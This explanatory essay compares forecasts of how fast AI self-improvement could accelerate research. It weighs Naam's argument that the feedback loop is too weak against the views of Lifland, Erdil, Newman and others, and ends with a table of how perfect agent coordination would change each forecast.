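In September 2026 Naam argued that, on the best data then available, the feedback loop in AI self-improvement would have to be roughly 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expected AI to improve far faster than almost any other technology.

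Naam argues mainly that ideas become harder to find, that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and that impressive gains in AI bring sharply diminishing returns. These arguments are mostly about β in the growth equation. If λ is now 0.5, eliminating every loss from parallel work would raise it to 1 and double r. A loop with a fifth of the necessary strength would then have two-fifths of it, so even perfect coordination could not make up for the shortfall.

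The size of the shortfall depends on how much AI already helps researchers. By Cunningham and colleagues' yardstick, the loop is strong enough if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds 15% to research effort. If each point adds only 1.5–3%, the loop is 5–10 times too weak. Reports from Anthropic's staff imply 9%, which may be too high but would make the loop too weak by a factor of less than two.

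The loop may also be getting stronger. Lifland and colleagues argue that each additional index point must recently have added more to research speed than the one before. They extend that trend and forecast a superhuman AI researcher between July and December 2027. Naam had also written that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report on Anthropic, published less than six weeks later, doesn't establish a runaway loop, but it greatly weakens any argument based on the absence of acceleration.

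Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, responded with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark put the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at 33 times the figure from OpenAI's own work and 41 times the figure from Google's. In another comparison, extrapolation put the frontier task length at 26.7 hours on 1 September, while OpenAI's central estimate works out at about 12 minutes. Naam adds that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October.

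His explanation is that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, whereas real work is messy. Some of that mess is probably organisational, because the information an agent needs may be in another team's records or in somebody's head. If so, part of the gap is a communication cost that better records could reduce. The finding most weakens forecasts that take benchmark time horizons at face value. It has less effect on forecasts based on the measured pace of a company's progress, because that pace already reflects how badly AI handles messy work.

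The comparison also contains little or no data from Anthropic, where the acceleration was measured. Naam blames Anthropic for this and calls it irresponsible to make METR redact its most compelling evidence.

### Two other forecasts of slower progress

Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, is much less confident than the AI Futures Project that an intelligence explosion is close. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that one would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. In earlier writing, he argued that research labour is a poor substitute for computing power, and that AI will need much more computing power and data before it can do every job. Better coordination among AI agents would not relieve either shortage, though it could help a company waste fewer experiments.

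Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur whose start-up became Google Docs, put more weight on organisations. In his 2023 article *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, he argued that an explosion was possible but not inevitable. A feedback loop can fade if each improvement leads to a smaller one. For example, if an improvement of 10 points leads to one of 8, then 6.4 and so on, the total never exceeds 50 points.

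Newman expected delays while people adjusted their work habits and project management. He also doubted that staff could easily move to the tasks AI had not automated. If those tasks needed a senior researcher, a junior programmer displaced by AI could not help. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model assumed that workers could be reassigned immediately. Senior researchers might also do their own work less well after losing touch with the details that AI now handled.

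One reader, who worked at OpenAI, accepted much of this but thought that research would go at least ten times faster if AI could do everything a good employee can. Newman's delays would then matter less, since they come from people changing how they work. His other reasons, such as the difficulty of finding training data for abilities beyond human level, would still apply.

Newman did not put a number on the speed of takeoff in 2023. In 2026, an article on his blog questioned how well *AI 2027* was doing. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The article objected that this figure came largely from benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the forecasters' own estimate, AI was adding only 17% as much to research speed as the scenario had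 predicted.

That was a fair criticism of an average that mixed very different things, but it relied on a figure that soon went out of date. If Lifland and colleagues are right about METR's report, the speed-up from AI is now five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. A company can therefore be slow to benefit from AI at first and then catch up quickly, either because the models improve or because people learn to use them.

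### Which disagreements are about coordination?

One way to sort the disagreements is to ask what would happen to each forecast if AI agents could coordinate perfectly from tomorrow.

| Forecast | Headline result | Main brake | Effect of perfect coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | Compute for experiments, harder ideas | Earlier automated coding, less effect later |
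| Davidson and Houlden | About a 60% chance of over three years' progress in under one | Harder ideas, limited compute | A larger initial jump and shorter doublings |
| Trammell | An explosion is likely, but its timing is uncertain | Tools for working in parallel, steps that must follow one another | Large, until sequential steps set the pace |
| Naam | The loop is 5–10 times too weak | Harder ideas, growing need for resources | Too small to sustain the loop |
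| Erdil | Median of 2040 for full automation | Compute and data | Small |
| Newman | An explosion is possible but not inevitable | Harder progress, data, compute, slow adjustment by people | Small, since his coordination problems are among people |

Of these disagreements, only the one over Trammell's ceiling centres on coordination among AI agents. The AI Futures Project and Erdil, whose dates are furthest apart, disagree mostly about compute and data. Naam disagrees with the forecasters mainly about how fast ideas get harder to find and how much AI already helps.

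Coordination between people and agents gets even less attention in the models. An exception is ronbodkin's forecast, which modifies the AI Futures Model so that researchers must divide their time between running experiments, judging the results and overseeing agents. This is closer to Lambert's picture of a researcher with too many agents to direct. But most of the delay in this forecast comes from another assumption, that AI learns only slowly to tell whether a better score means a more useful model.
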